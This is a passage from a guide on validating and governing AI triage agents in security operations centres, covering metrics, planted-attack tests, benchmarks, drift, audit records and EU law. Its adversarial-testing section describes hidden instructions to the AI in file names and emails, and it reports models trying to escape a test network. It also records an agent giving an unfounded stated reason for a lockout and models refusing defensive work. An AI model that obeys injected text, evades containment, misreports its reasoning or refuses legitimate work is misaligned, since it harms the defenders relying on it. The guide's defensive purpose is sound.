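| Always answers "harmless" | 99.9% | 0 | 100% |
| Misses half the attack alerts, raises no false alarms | 99.95% | 0.67 | 50% |
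| Misses 1% of attack alerts, flags 1% of harmless ones | 99.0% | 0.16 | 1% |

The AI that misses half the attack alerts has by far the best kappa, because kappa gives false alarms and missed attacks equal weight. In real tests by Tsegai and colleagues, the best of five common agent designs missed 40% of attack alerts. Its kappa, calculated from their reported figures, is still about 0.70, which counts as "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale.

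Analysts also make mistakes, and if an analyst and the AI both close an alert from a real attack, the comparison counts it as a success. Sending every disagreement to a second analyst will reveal mistakes that only the first analyst or only the AI made, but not mistakes they share. A SOC can use kappa to reject an AI that merely gives the most common verdict. It needs precision and recall to evaluate the AI further, though recall is harder to measure.

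### What a random check of closed alerts can show

Suppose analysts re-investigate 300 randomly chosen alerts that the AI closed and find no attacks. If 1% of all closed alerts came from attacks, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A higher share would make that result even less likely, so the 95% upper limit on the share of closed alerts that came from attacks is about 1%. When a sample of n alerts contains no attacks, this limit is roughly 3/n.

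A limit of 1% is too loose when so few alerts are attacks. The AI closes about 9,890 alerts a day, so the limit allows about 99 missed attack alerts, although only ten arrive each day. The check therefore can't rule out that the AI closed all ten. An AI that closed every alert without examining any would pass 74% of the time.

To show that the AI misses no more than one attack alert a day, analysts would have to re-check about 30,000 randomly chosen closed alerts and find no attacks. At four minutes each, this would take 2,000 analyst-hours, and the result would hold only if the analysts recognised every attack they saw. When attacks are this rare, establishing recall (the share of attacks the AI catches) through random checks would take more analyst time than a SOC would spend.

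Targeted checks find more mistakes per hour than random ones. In the tests by Tsegai and colleagues, closures by the common designs were about twice as likely to be wrong when the searches had found no records. A SOC could check such closures first, along with those involving powerful accounts or new types of alert. However, a targeted sample doesn't directly measure the error rate among the other closed alerts. Small random checks are still worth doing because they can reveal a gross fault, such as an AI that closes every alert from one security tool.

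Each attack that the SOC discovers by other means also provides some evidence. Investigators can look up every alert the attack raised and see what the AI did with it. These cases will be few, but they come from real attacks rather than invented ones.

### Planting attacks

Real attacks are rare, so a SOC can test the AI with staged ones. Testers with permission can attack marked machines, or engineers can insert recorded attacks into the live logs after changing the times and names. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) uses recordings of 106 attack procedures disguised in this way. Because the testers know which alerts come from attacks, they can count the ones the AI misses.

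If the testers plant 60 attacks and the AI misses none, the same calculation puts the 95% upper limit on the miss rate at 4.9%. Much smaller tests prove very little. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect recall for a language-model agent on six invented alerts, four of them apparently attacks, while the fixed rules it was compared with missed one. The paper concludes that such triage can reduce missed detections.

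| Attacks planted | Missed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 0 | 53% |
| 60 | 0 | 4.9% |
| 60 | 1 | 7.7% |
| 60 | 2 | 10% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |

The test allows the AI one miss in 60 attacks because a good AI would often fail if it had to catch them all. An AI that catches 99% of attacks would catch all 60 only 55% of the time, but it would pass 88% of the time with one miss allowed. An AI that misses 10% of attacks would still pass only about 1% of the time.

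The limit holds only for attacks like those planted. If the 60 are spread evenly over ten types, catching all six of one type still leaves a possible miss rate of up to 39% for that type. A system can also have a good overall figure and miss every attack of one type. The improved design by Tsegai and colleagues caught 97% of attack alerts but missed all three that came from service scanning, in which an attacker looks for programs to connect to. Three alerts are too few to prove a general weakness, but they are a good reason to test more of that type. A SOC should plant the most examples of the attack type that would harm it most, which is more likely to be a quiet login with a stolen password than a noisy scan.

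Tests must also be hard for the AI to recognise. If every planted attack comes from a machine called "redteam-01", a language model may just flag that name. Someone on duty has to know which attacks are planted, so that analysts don't shut down a real server in response to a test. Engineers also have to keep the planted cases out of the AI's training data, or the next test will measure what the AI remembers instead of how well it detects attacks.

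### Public benchmarks

Before spending weeks on its own tests, a SOC can use public benchmarks to decide which AI to try. These benchmarks differ greatly in how much help they give the model.

Some tests resemble exams. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a project of Meta and the security vendor CrowdStrike, uses multiple-choice questions about malware logs and threat reports. A model gets credit only if it selects every correct option and no wrong one.

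Other benchmarks require the model to search logs but specify what to look for. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) contains 589 questions about eight simulated attacks on a fictional company and gives partial credit for finding an intermediate step. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) uses 31 questions about a defaced website and a ransomware infection, taken from a public Splunk competition. For 23 of them, the model also received background from earlier questions.

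The hardest benchmarks require the model to find the attack on its own. Chona and colleagues gave models 75,000 to 135,000 raw Windows log records, with no questions to guide them, and asked for the exact times of the malicious events. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three leads, only one of them from an attack, and required a report citing the log records behind each finding.

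| Benchmark | Task | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Deason and colleagues | Answer questions about malware logs | 23–34% correct |
| Deason and colleagues | Answer questions about images of threat reports | 43–53% correct |
| Wu and colleagues | Find answers in the logs of a known attack | Best: 0.606 out of 1 (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Kassianik and colleagues | Investigate two known attacks | Best: 93.9% of points (Claude Opus 4.8) |
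| Chona and colleagues | Find malicious events without guidance | Best: 3.8% of events (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Wang and colleagues | Reconstruct an attack from leads | Average of 11 models: enough evidence for 44.3% of findable attack actions, cited for 25.0% |
| Tsegai and colleagues | Close or escalate alerts | Improved design: 96.9% of attack alerts caught (GPT-4.1) |

Results range from 3.8% to 96.9%, so it makes no sense to ask how good AI is at "SOC work" in general. Part of the spread exists because the models date from different years. The results for malware questions are from 2025, and newer models may do much better. On the Splunk questions, for example, GPT-5.5 got about 81% of the points and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, got 91%. On the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, Microsoft (2025) reported a best score of 56.2%, for GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.5 later reached 60.6%.

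The high scores on the Splunk questions overstate the models' ability. The questions come from a 2017 competition whose answers are public. Kassianik and colleagues found that models could recover a substantial number of answers without any tools, so the test partly measures what the models remember. The questions also assume that an attack happened, so a model never has to decide that nothing did, which is the right answer for nearly every alert in a real SOC.

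The low scores may understate the AI's usefulness, because an analyst doesn't need every malicious event to discover an intrusion. An AI that finds 3.8% of them may still find the attack. But Chona and colleagues set a minimum for unsupervised use, which is finding at least half the events for every type of attacker goal, and the best model met it for only 5 of the 13 types. The benchmark comes from the security vendor Simbian, and MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models* gives the same model a 46% average success rate on a different measure. A buyer who sees only one of these numbers could misjudge the model.

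Tsegai and colleagues set the task most like triage of these, since the AI starts from an alert and must find its own evidence. They also tested their design on a second simulated network, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts. This is encouraging, but with only 20 attack alerts, the miss rate could be as high as 22%. Both networks came from the same family of datasets, and the researchers say the design still needs testing on independently collected SOC data.

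Changing the available logs can affect which attack actions an AI agent's reports support, even when the average score hardly moves. When Wang and colleagues gave agents only the logs from individual computers, the share of attack actions that the agents' reports supported fell by 1.6 percentage points. Yet 35.5% of the actions supported earlier were no longer supported, although the evidence was still available, and other actions had gained support. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, because each setting had its own run. Still, a SOC that drops a log source should repeat its replay tests and compare the results attack by attack.

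Benchmarks can also score answers incorrectly. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) warns about evaluations that use pattern matching to extract a verdict from a model's free text, and proposes a shared standard with 13 categories, including one for normal traffic. A SOC's own tests can have the same scoring problem. For example, a program that searches for the word "attack" will misread "this is not an attack". It is safer to make the AI put its verdict in a fixed field and to count unreadable answers separately.

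For detection engineers, *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) offers a benchmark in which an agent reads threat reports and writes detection rules, which are then tested against emulated attacks. Like the other benchmarks, it can help a SOC choose what to try, but none of them can replace shadow mode because none includes the SOC's own backup jobs, unusual software and travelling employees.

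### Different answers to the same alert

A language model's verdict on an alert can vary between runs, so testing each alert once is not enough. Chakraborty and colleagues report stable results across repeated runs, but an average may stay the same while individual verdicts change. Two models that Tsegai and colleagues tested on 300 alerts made the same number of each kind of error but disagreed on two alerts.

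A SOC can measure how consistent the AI's verdicts are by replaying each alert five times and counting how many verdicts change. An AI that catches a certain attack in four runs out of five would usually pass a single test, then miss that attack a fifth of the time in use. Repeats don't count as extra attacks. Replaying 60 attacks five times gives 300 results but doesn't justify the 1% limit for 300 planted attacks, because five runs of one attack are weak evidence of how the AI would handle a different one.

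A majority vote over several runs may not help. In tests by Tsegai and colleagues, one common design missed 116 of the 225 attack alerts in a single run and 122 in a majority vote over three runs.

### Drift and model changes

An AI that passes every stage can still become less accurate if the company installs new backup software, a log format changes, or attackers adopt a technique that is new to the AI. This change in accuracy is called drift, and the daily figures that a SOC already collects may not show it.

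The hypothetical AI flags about 110 alerts a day, though chance alone usually makes that number vary between about 90 and 130. If its recall fell from 99% to 50%, it would flag only five fewer alerts a day, and nobody would notice the drop within that normal variation. The daily count does change quickly with other faults, such as a bad update that doubles the false alarms.

Planting attacks continuously is a better way to detect a fall in recall. With 15 a week, the SOC has 60 results every four weeks and can apply the same pass mark as before, failing the AI if it misses two or more. An AI whose recall has fallen to 90% would fail almost 99% of the time. An AI that still has 99% recall would fail about 12% of the time, or once or twice a year. It is probably sensible to suspend automatic closing while engineers investigate a failure, and to repeat the earlier stages only if they find a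 real decline.

Vendors can change an AI overnight by replacing its language model. Elastic argues that if the SOC has written down the investigation method separately, evidence of good performance can carry over to the new model and a targeted check is enough. Results from Tsegai and colleagues suggest that the check has to be thorough. They ran the same instructions on five freely available models, and recall ranged from 9% to 100%. Model size was a poor guide to performance. A small Qwen model matched GPT-4.1, while one more than ten times larger caught only 61% of attack alerts.

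A new model may also refuse work that the old one did. Developers train models to decline requests that could help attackers, and a SOC's requests often contain malware and stolen passwords. Kassianik and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 refused in 5 of 93 runs on the defensive questions, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 2 of 93. On offensive tasks, where the safeguards apply more directly, GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of 117 runs, compared with 7 for GPT-5.5. A SOC should test that an alert stays open for a person to handle when the AI refuses to work on it.

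When a vendor announces a change, the SOC can run the new model in shadow mode while the old one keeps working. The new model takes over only after it passes replay and shadow-mode tests. The old model's record should not give the new one permission to act, so the new model's first weeks of action need the same limits and close review that the old model had at first.

To detect unannounced changes to the AI, engineers can give it the same 100 old alerts every night and compare its verdicts with the previous night's. They need to keep the answers out of any memory the AI has. If one or two verdicts normally change, but twelve change on a night when the SOC changed nothing, someone should call the vendor. This test can't show whether the AI is still good at catching new attacks.

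### Trying to fool the AI

Planted attacks show how the AI handles attackers who ignore it, while adversarial testing covers attackers who try to interfere with it. Testers might put an instruction to the AI in a file name or an email, set off decoy alerts to use up its rate cap, or switch off a log source halfway through an investigation. They should be able to see the AI's responses and adjust their attacks, since a real attacker will try more than one wording.

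Sampling arithmetic doesn't work for hidden instructions. An AI that resists 59 of 60 is not 98% safe, because an attacker can keep using the one that succeeded. The useful test result is what a successful instruction could cause, so testers should also assume that the model has been taken over and use the agent's credentials to send forbidden requests directly to the gateway. The gateway, unlike the model, follows fixed rules, so it is reasonable to require it to block every forbidden request.

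Logging systems also need testing, because an attacker who can overload one may not have to fool the AI. In PCQuest, Aaron Bugal of Sophos recommends checking that systems still record important events under heavy load and in unexpected conditions.

These tests should run in a test network with strict limits on outgoing connections, because a capable model may try to leave it, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

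### Drills with the AI switched off

The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to test how they would maintain their defences when the AI fails, is compromised or gives unreliable results. A failure disrupts more work when the AI handles a larger share of it. Bugal says Sophos's automated functions close more than half the cases in its managed service. If such a provider lost its AI, its analysts' caseload would at least double.

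At the invented company the jump would be far larger. During a four-hour drill, analysts would face about 1,670 alerts instead of the usual 18. They can't read them all, so the SOC needs a fallback order that doesn't depend on the AI. It could start with alerts on the never-close list, which would number about 80 if the list covers 5% of the total. At four minutes per alert, two analysts could finish these before the drill ends. The rest would wait until the AI is back, and leadership should know this in advance.

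For the first drills, the AI can keep running in shadow mode while a supervisor watches its verdicts and steps in if it flags a serious attack that the analysts have missed. Afterwards the SOC can compare the analysts' findings with the AI's, which also shows whether the analysts have kept their skills. At some point, engineers also have to disconnect the AI completely, at a quiet time, to find faults that appear only when it is gone, such as a playbook that waits forever for its answer or a ticket system that can't open a case without it.

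An AI that fails silently is harder to deal with than one that stops. Engineers can rehearse a silent failure on a copy of the alert stream by replacing the AI with a program that calls every alert harmless, then timing how long the monitoring takes to raise an alarm. The real AI flags four or five alerts an hour, so two hours without a flag should be enough to trigger the alarm. If the program hides only alerts about a single server, the number of flagged alerts will look normal, and the SOC will probably notice only if somebody has planted a test attack on that server.

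## Records, review after errors and legal duties

Even a well-tested AI will sometimes lock out the wrong person or close an alert about a real attack. To find out why, the SOC needs records made at the time of the decision, because the AI's answers can vary between runs, and the model, logs and threat feeds may have changed before anyone investigates.

### What to record

Suppose an agent is allowed to disable ordinary staff accounts at night if two independent signs point to an attacker. One night it locks out a customer-service employee who is working from home. The record below is invented.

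| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Input | 02:13: login from Bucharest, 40 minutes after a login from Chicago |
| Versions | Model 5.2, prompt 14, lockout rule 3 |
| Tool calls and results | Location lookup: Bucharest. Login history: no earlier login from this network |
| Evidence cited | Impossible travel; unfamiliar network |
| Stated reason | "Two independent signs of a stolen password. No planned change explains the login." |
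| Proposed action | Disable the account for up to eight hours |
| Approver | Head of the SOC, through a standing permission; nobody approved this lockout individually |
| Result | 02:14: the identity system confirms that the account is disabled |
| Review | 02:26: the analyst on duty leaves the account disabled |
| Reversal | 05:40: the help desk restores the account |

The record has to include both what the agent asked each tool for and what the tool returned. If someone later corrects a location database, a new lookup will no longer show what the agent saw. Version numbers for prompts and rules are useful only if the SOC keeps a copy of each version. For a vendor's model, the SOC may know only a product name that covers several versions, so it needs the exact time of the decision to ask the vendor which version was running.

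Closed alerts need equally full records, because any of them could turn out to be a missed attack. Storing these records is affordable, since 10,000 alerts a day at 200 kilobytes per investigation would produce about 730 gigabytes a year. Searching them is the bigger problem, since the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that agent logs are often repetitive and loosely structured. Fixed fields like those in the table help, as does a shared case number when several agents work on one alert.

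The SOC should also record actions that the AI requested but did not carry out. The agencies advise giving priority to cases where a guardrail intervened or a person refused an agent's request. These cases can reveal a fault before it locks anyone out.

### Why the AI's explanation is not proof

Part of the reason the agent recorded for the lockout is unfounded. The agent wrote that no planned change explained the login, but its tool calls show that it never searched for one.

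A language model generates its explanation as text, just as it does its verdict, and the explanation may not describe how it reached that verdict. The agencies note that developers typically train models to produce text resembling material that people rate highly. An explanation written after the verdict can't have caused it, while reasoning written beforehand can influence the verdict but may omit other factors that mattered. A plausible explanation can also accompany a wrong verdict, as it did for the planted errors in Bono's phishing trial.

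A SOC can record the data, the searches and the reason the model gave, but it can't record the model's real reason in the same way. The field for the model's reason should therefore have a label such as "stated reason", so that an auditor doesn't mistake it for a finding. Some advice on AI in SOCs expects too much of models' explanations. In Rowe's *Trust in AI SOC*, Brett Candon of Dropzone AI, which sells AI tools for SOCs, argues that investigation reports need to show which hypotheses the AI tested and how it reached its conclusions. Camilotti, in *AI Governance in the SOC*, wants audit trails to capture why the model concluded what it did.

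Comparing the explanation with the tool logs exposes false claims about what the agent did. To learn what influenced the verdict, engineers can change one piece of evidence and run the case again. If the agent locks the account in all 20 reruns with the original data, but in only one of 20 when engineers replace Bucharest with Chicago, the location clearly mattered, whether or not the explanation mentions it. These reruns show how the AI tends to treat such cases, but they can't establish exactly what happened inside the model at 02:14.

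### Where to keep the records

The agent should have no write access to the logs, so the gateway and the security tools should record searches and actions. The agent supplies only its cited evidence and stated reason, which separate software copies into the store.

Even administrators should not be able to change old entries. Some storage systems let users add entries but not alter or delete them before a set date. Each entry can also contain a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, which is a short code calculated from that entry's contents. If someone later changes an entry, it will no longer match its fingerprint. Someone who controls the whole store could recalculate every fingerprint, so the SOC should regularly send the latest one to a separate system.

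None of this proves that an entry was true when it was written. The agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. In the example, the identity system's own log confirms the lockout. The gateway also needs temporary storage for records in case the main store fails. Otherwise, an attacker who disables the main store could stop containment or make it untraceable.

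Candon points out that SOC data often contains personal data, such as usernames and the contents of messages. The SOC therefore has to limit access to the records and decide when to delete them. Keeping closure records for only 30 days would protect privacy, but the records would be gone if investigators discovered an intrusion after three months.

### Reviewing the lockout

The help desk should first get the employee working again. It should call her on a number already in her personnel file, because a thief could also phone and ask for the account back. She waited almost three and a half hours, mainly because the help desk didn't open until 05:30. A night telephone number would shorten the next lockout, even without improvements to the AI.

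The analysts then look for other cases with the same cause and find that the agent had locked out three other employees. At midnight the company had moved its remote-access service to a new provider, and the location database wrongly placed that provider's addresses in Bucharest. Four wrongful lockouts are within leadership's weekly limit of five, but waiting for two more would make no sense when anyone working from home could be locked out next.

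**The same database could also have led the AI to dismiss real attacks.** The analysts find 200 alerts from the past month that the AI closed partly because the database placed a login in Chicago. Checking them at four minutes each takes about 13 hours. One login actually came from a hosting company abroad and was made with a stolen password. This case takes priority over the lockouts. The analysts end the session, change the password and trace what the intruder did before they resume investigating why the AI closed the alert.

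Next, the SOC has to decide what failed in the lockout. More than one answer can be right.

| Possible failure | Question | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Does the AI decide correctly when it has the right location? | Yes, in 60 out of 60 reruns, so the wrong location was a cause |
| Model | Did the AI follow its instructions? | No, it skipped a required search for planned changes |
| Permission | Did the rule allow more than the SOC intended? | Yes, both "independent" signs came from the same new network address |
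| Approval or review | Could a person have stopped or quickly reversed the action? | Yes, but the analyst read only the agent's summary |

If the SOC blamed only the data, it would correct the database and probably have the same problem after the next network change. The agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method that looks for root causes across the whole system rather than in one faulty part. Here, the SOC might find that the network team had no procedure for telling it about planned changes.

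While engineers work on the problem, the SOC lowers the AI's autonomy for the affected decisions. The agent drops from L3 to L2 for lockouts based on location, so a person has to approve each one. Waiting for approval gives a real thief more time, so the agent may still end suspicious sessions without it. The AI may no longer close alerts about unusual logins, but it can keep isolating laptops as long as those decisions don't depend on the location database.

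Before restoring the permissions, the SOC retests the AI on both the lockouts and the missed attack. Making the AI trust every login through the remote-access service would be an easy way to prevent these lockouts, but it would also help a thief with a stolen password. The engineers should include that attack in the test, then return the AI to shadow mode.

### Whether SOC tools are high-risk under the EU AI Act

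The agencies' advice on records and reviews is voluntary, but the law can impose similar duties. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires such systems to record events automatically, and Article 26 requires organisations that use them to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A SOC tool could count as high-risk because it is used in critical infrastructure or because it affects employees.

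The Act's high-risk rule for critical infrastructure covers AI intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. This is narrower than Camilotti's statement that the Act classifies AI used in critical infrastructure as high-risk. Recital 55, part of the Act's introductory text, excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals don't create duties.

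The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this exclusion to several security tools, including an AI decoy system that identifies and neutralises threats in real time. Automatic response alone therefore doesn't seem to make a security tool high-risk. The draft would also limit the infrastructure category to operators that a member state has formally identified as critical.

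**It is unsettled whether an agent that can interrupt physical equipment is a safety component under the EU's AI Act.** One example is an agent that can isolate the computer controlling a water company's pumps. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page excludes an AI that monitors an energy grid's networks for attacks, but that AI only alerts staff and runs independently of the grid's control systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, defines a safety component partly by whether its failure endangers people or property. A wrongful isolation could do that even if the agent's only purpose is cybersecurity.

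The draft guidelines support the exclusion because they require a direct safety role. But they date from May, before the amendment, and a court could give more weight to the binding definition. An operator can avoid most of the uncertainty by not giving the agent access to control systems.

The employment category covers AI that employers use to monitor or evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. The European Commission counts employee risk profiling as evaluating behaviour, but excludes AI that employers use only to protect property and company assets. AI that scores how likely it is that someone has stolen an employee's password is probably outside the category. If the SOC sends the same score to the employee's manager for an appraisal, the exclusion no longer applies.

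Under the draft, requiring human approval would not change the classification, because the classification depends on the intended purpose. A vendor also could not avoid the rules by dividing the work among several agents, because linked agents count as one system under the draft if together they serve a high-risk purpose.

A short security lockout also differs from the account suspensions that the European Commission treats as high-risk. Its *Employment* page gives the example of a tutoring platform that suspends tutors for a month because of low performance scores, whereas the customer-service employee lost access for a few hours because of a suspected theft. A security AI that locks self-employed couriers out of a delivery platform for weeks would be harder to classify, because the draft says lengthy or frequent suspensions can have similar effects to termination.

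SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* explains that these guidelines will remain non-binding after adoption and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give a binding interpretation. Authorities are still expected to use the guidelines as a benchmark, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026).

Under the amendment, the high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027 to the infrastructure and employment uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date generally comes under these duties only if its design later changes significantly. It is unclear whether replacing a SOC agent's language model would count as a significant change. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design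 has not changed.

Organisations in the European Union that provide or use AI, including SOCs, must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whether or not their tools are high-risk. They no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. Training analysts on how the AI fails would be a sensible way to meet this duty.

### When a locked account falls under GDPR Article 22

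The amendment leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force for personal data that AI systems process. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The lockout at 02:14 was automated, since nobody looked at the case until 12 minutes later. But losing access for three and a half hours probably doesn't affect an employee significantly if she is still paid. The effect could be significant for an agency worker who loses a night's wages, and very likely would be for a courier who loses several weeks' income. How courts would treat a short security lockout is unsettled.

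A decision may fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if an analyst has to click to approve it. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score. By analogy, an AI's verdict might count as the decision if analysts almost always follow it, though that case concerned lending.

Article 22 of the GDPR allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent is a weak basis at work, because employees may not feel free to refuse. An employer that relies on a contract or consent must let the employee reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. If an automated response locks an employee out of an account, a telephone number that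 someone answers at night would serve this purpose and also shorten the lockout.

The employee may also have a right to an explanation. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice ruled that people can ask for the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The agent's stated reason might not meet that requirement, since part of it was unfounded. The lockout rule and the record of tool calls would be a much better basis for the explanation.

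### Incident reports and management responsibility

Two other European laws deal more directly with SOC work. NIS2, a directive that member states apply through national law, covers cybersecurity for organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies directly to banks, insurers and other financial firms. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has disclosure rules for public companies, and New York has a cybersecurity regulation for the financial firms it supervises.

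| Rule | First report | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident | Fuller notice within 72 hours; final report within a month of that notice |
| DORA, Article 19 and its technical standards | Within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Update within 72 hours of the first report; final report within a month of the latest update |
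| SEC, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Within four business days of deciding that an incident is material | Amendment when missing information becomes available |
| New York, 23 NYCRR 500 | Within 72 hours of determining that a reportable incident has occurred | Updates as new information emerges |

These deadlines are as originally adopted or as later set in technical standards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR and to EU incident reporting rules, so an organisation should check the current wording.

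**An AI's mistake can be a reportable incident.** NIS2's definition of an incident includes events that compromise the availability of data or services, even when there is no attacker. Four locked accounts would hardly be significant enough to report, but wrongly stopping a payment server might be if it caused severe disruption or financial loss. The SEC's definition is less clear because it refers to an "unauthorized occurrence". The SEC has said that accidents can qualify, but an AI agent that stops a server with valid permission may not have done anything unauthorised.

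Senior managers cannot leave these matters entirely to the SOC or a vendor. Article 20 of NIS2 requires management bodies to approve and oversee cybersecurity measures, and requires member states to ensure that these bodies can be held liable for infringements. DORA makes a financial firm's management body ultimately responsible for technology risk, and the firm remains fully responsible when it buys technology services from others. Neither law specifies which containment actions an AI may take alone.

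Some of the rules also require records and reviews like those in the lockout example. DORA requires financial firms to record incidents and to identify, document and address their root causes. Commission Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 applies NIS2 to cloud companies, managed security providers and certain other digital businesses. It requires them to protect logs from unauthorised changes and, where appropriate, to review incidents. They must also monitor their systems in a way that minimises false positives and false negatives, which is close to a legal duty to test a SOC's AI for both kinds of error.

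New York's regulation requires firms to keep certain security audit trails for at least three years and to include root-cause analysis in their incident response plans. It doesn't mention an AI agent's prompts or tool calls, so it is unsettled whether those belong in the audit trail. If the agent can disable accounts, keeping its prompts and tool calls for the same three years is safer, because without them the firm may be unable to explain how an incident happened.

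## How many teams have such rules, and what is missing

In three surveys from 2026, between 32% and 41% of security staff reported some settled arrangement for AI, such as a strict policy, a formal risk programme or a defined workflow. None of these surveys counted the SOCs whose software stops an AI from exceeding a limit, so nobody knows how common these software guardrails are.

SANS ran two of the surveys. In July, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reported answers from 536 security and IT practitioners and, separately, 57 senior security leaders. Fourteen companies sponsored that survey, including Google, Microsoft and the automation vendor Swimlane (SANS Institute, 2026), and Bromiley works for the AI vendor Prophet Security. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) covers 444 people who work in monitoring or security operations, and the security vendor Horizon3.ai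 sponsored it. Cyware (2026), which sells threat-intelligence and automation software, ran the third survey, polling just over 100 people at RSA Conference, a security-industry event.

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Bromiley | 536 practitioners | Using generative AI for security tasks under strict policy | 41% |
| Bromiley | 536 practitioners | A formal AI risk management and compliance programme | 36% |
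| Bromiley | 57 leaders | The same | 50% |
| Crowley | 444 SOC staff | AI as a defined part of SOC operations | 36% |
| Cyware | Just over 100 conference attendees | Clearly defined governance or guardrails for AI security tools | 32% |

The percentages are similar but measure different things. A company that forbids staff to paste customer data into a chatbot can truthfully report a strict policy, even if its containment agent has permission to isolate any server. A SOC whose gateway allows only five isolations an hour may belong to a company with no AI risk programme. A defined workflow may specify when analysts use the AI but not limit what the AI can do.

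Even "guardrail" has no fixed meaning in these surveys. *What Security Professionals at RSAC2026 Told Us About AI and Threat Intelligence* (Vandenberg, 2026) describes the same Cyware poll, but reports that 56% are developing "guardrails" and 32.1% already have "policies". *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Help Net Security, 2026), which covers a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, uses the word for instructions and constraints built into the AI, so a SOC could have guardrails in this sense and still have no limits outside the model.

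Another 39% of the practitioners in Bromiley's survey said their organisation used generative AI for security tasks informally, with no policy. Among organisations that use it for such tasks, the share with a strict policy therefore rises to about half.

### Small changes in wording, large changes in the figures

SANS asked SOC staff, "Is AI/ML a defined part of your SOC operations?" Of those who responded, 36% said yes and 43% said they used such tools outside the defined workflow. Crowley adds the two to get the headline figure of 79% using AI. The rest either worked where the tools were prohibited or did not know.

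Other surveys also produce both a modest and an impressive figure from the same answers. The table includes a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners that the research firm ViB ran for Prophet Security, and a survey of over 700 security leaders by the vendor Gurucul and Cybersecurity Insiders. BetaNews' *87 percent of organizations are turning to AI-powered SOC tools* reports the Gurucul survey.

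| Survey | Narrower figure | Broader figure |
|---|---|---|
| Crowley | 36% have AI in a defined workflow | 79% use AI at all |
| Cyware | 32% have defined guardrails | 88% have them or are developing them |
| Kohgadai | 40% run AI in the SOC | 96% run, pilot or evaluate it |
| BetaNews | 31% use AI across core detection and response | 87% deploy, pilot or evaluate it |

The 32% figure is the more useful of Cyware's figures because a company still writing its rules has none for an analyst to follow yet. It is imprecise, though, because even if Cyware had chosen 100 people at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 24% to 42%.

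Some of the survey's conclusions go beyond its questions. Crowley writes that most respondents use AI without governance or consistent validation, but the question was only about defined workflows. A SOC could use a tool informally and still check its output carefully. Crowley's concern is reasonable, because informal use is harder to supervise, but the survey did not measure how much of it goes unchecked.

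### Leaders report more rules than practitioners do

Half of the leaders in the SANS AI survey reported a formal AI risk programme, compared with 36% of practitioners. The practitioners' figure has hardly changed from 35% in 2025, but the share of security teams with a role in governing their company's AI rose from 68% to 76% over the same period. One respondent described that role as drafting governance and giving advice that leadership ignores.

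The survey doesn't firmly support Bromiley's claim that the 14-point gap between leaders and practitioners is a real difference in perception, mainly because only 57 leaders took part. If both groups were random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from almost zero to about 28 points. Bromiley also doesn't report matching leaders with practitioners from the same organisation, so the leaders may work for companies that are more likely to have a programme. He adds that some leaders claim both a formal programme and an early stage of policy writing, but the two shares, 50% and 44%, add up to 94%, so there need not be any overlap.

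Other surveys make it more plausible that leaders and practitioners see their SOCs differently. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 18% of chief information security officers said that AI could act independently in their SOC, compared with 9% of threat analysts. In Crowley's survey, 59% of his separate group of 69 leaders said management paid close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, but only 32% of practitioners agreed. That question had nothing to do with AI, so leaders may take a more favourable view of their organisations in general.

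Analysts who don't know about a guardrail programme can't follow its rules, though a cap on isolations would still work. A security leader could check what analysts know in an afternoon by asking five of them which alerts the AI may never close and who can switch off automatic containment.

### How much autonomy teams report

Estimates of the share of SOCs that let AI act without approval range from 14% to 53%. The highest comes from the security startup Strike48's survey of 534 security and IT leaders, described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*. The table groups each survey's answers into two columns.

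| Survey | A person decides every action, or the AI takes none | The AI may take at least some actions alone |
|---|---:|---:|
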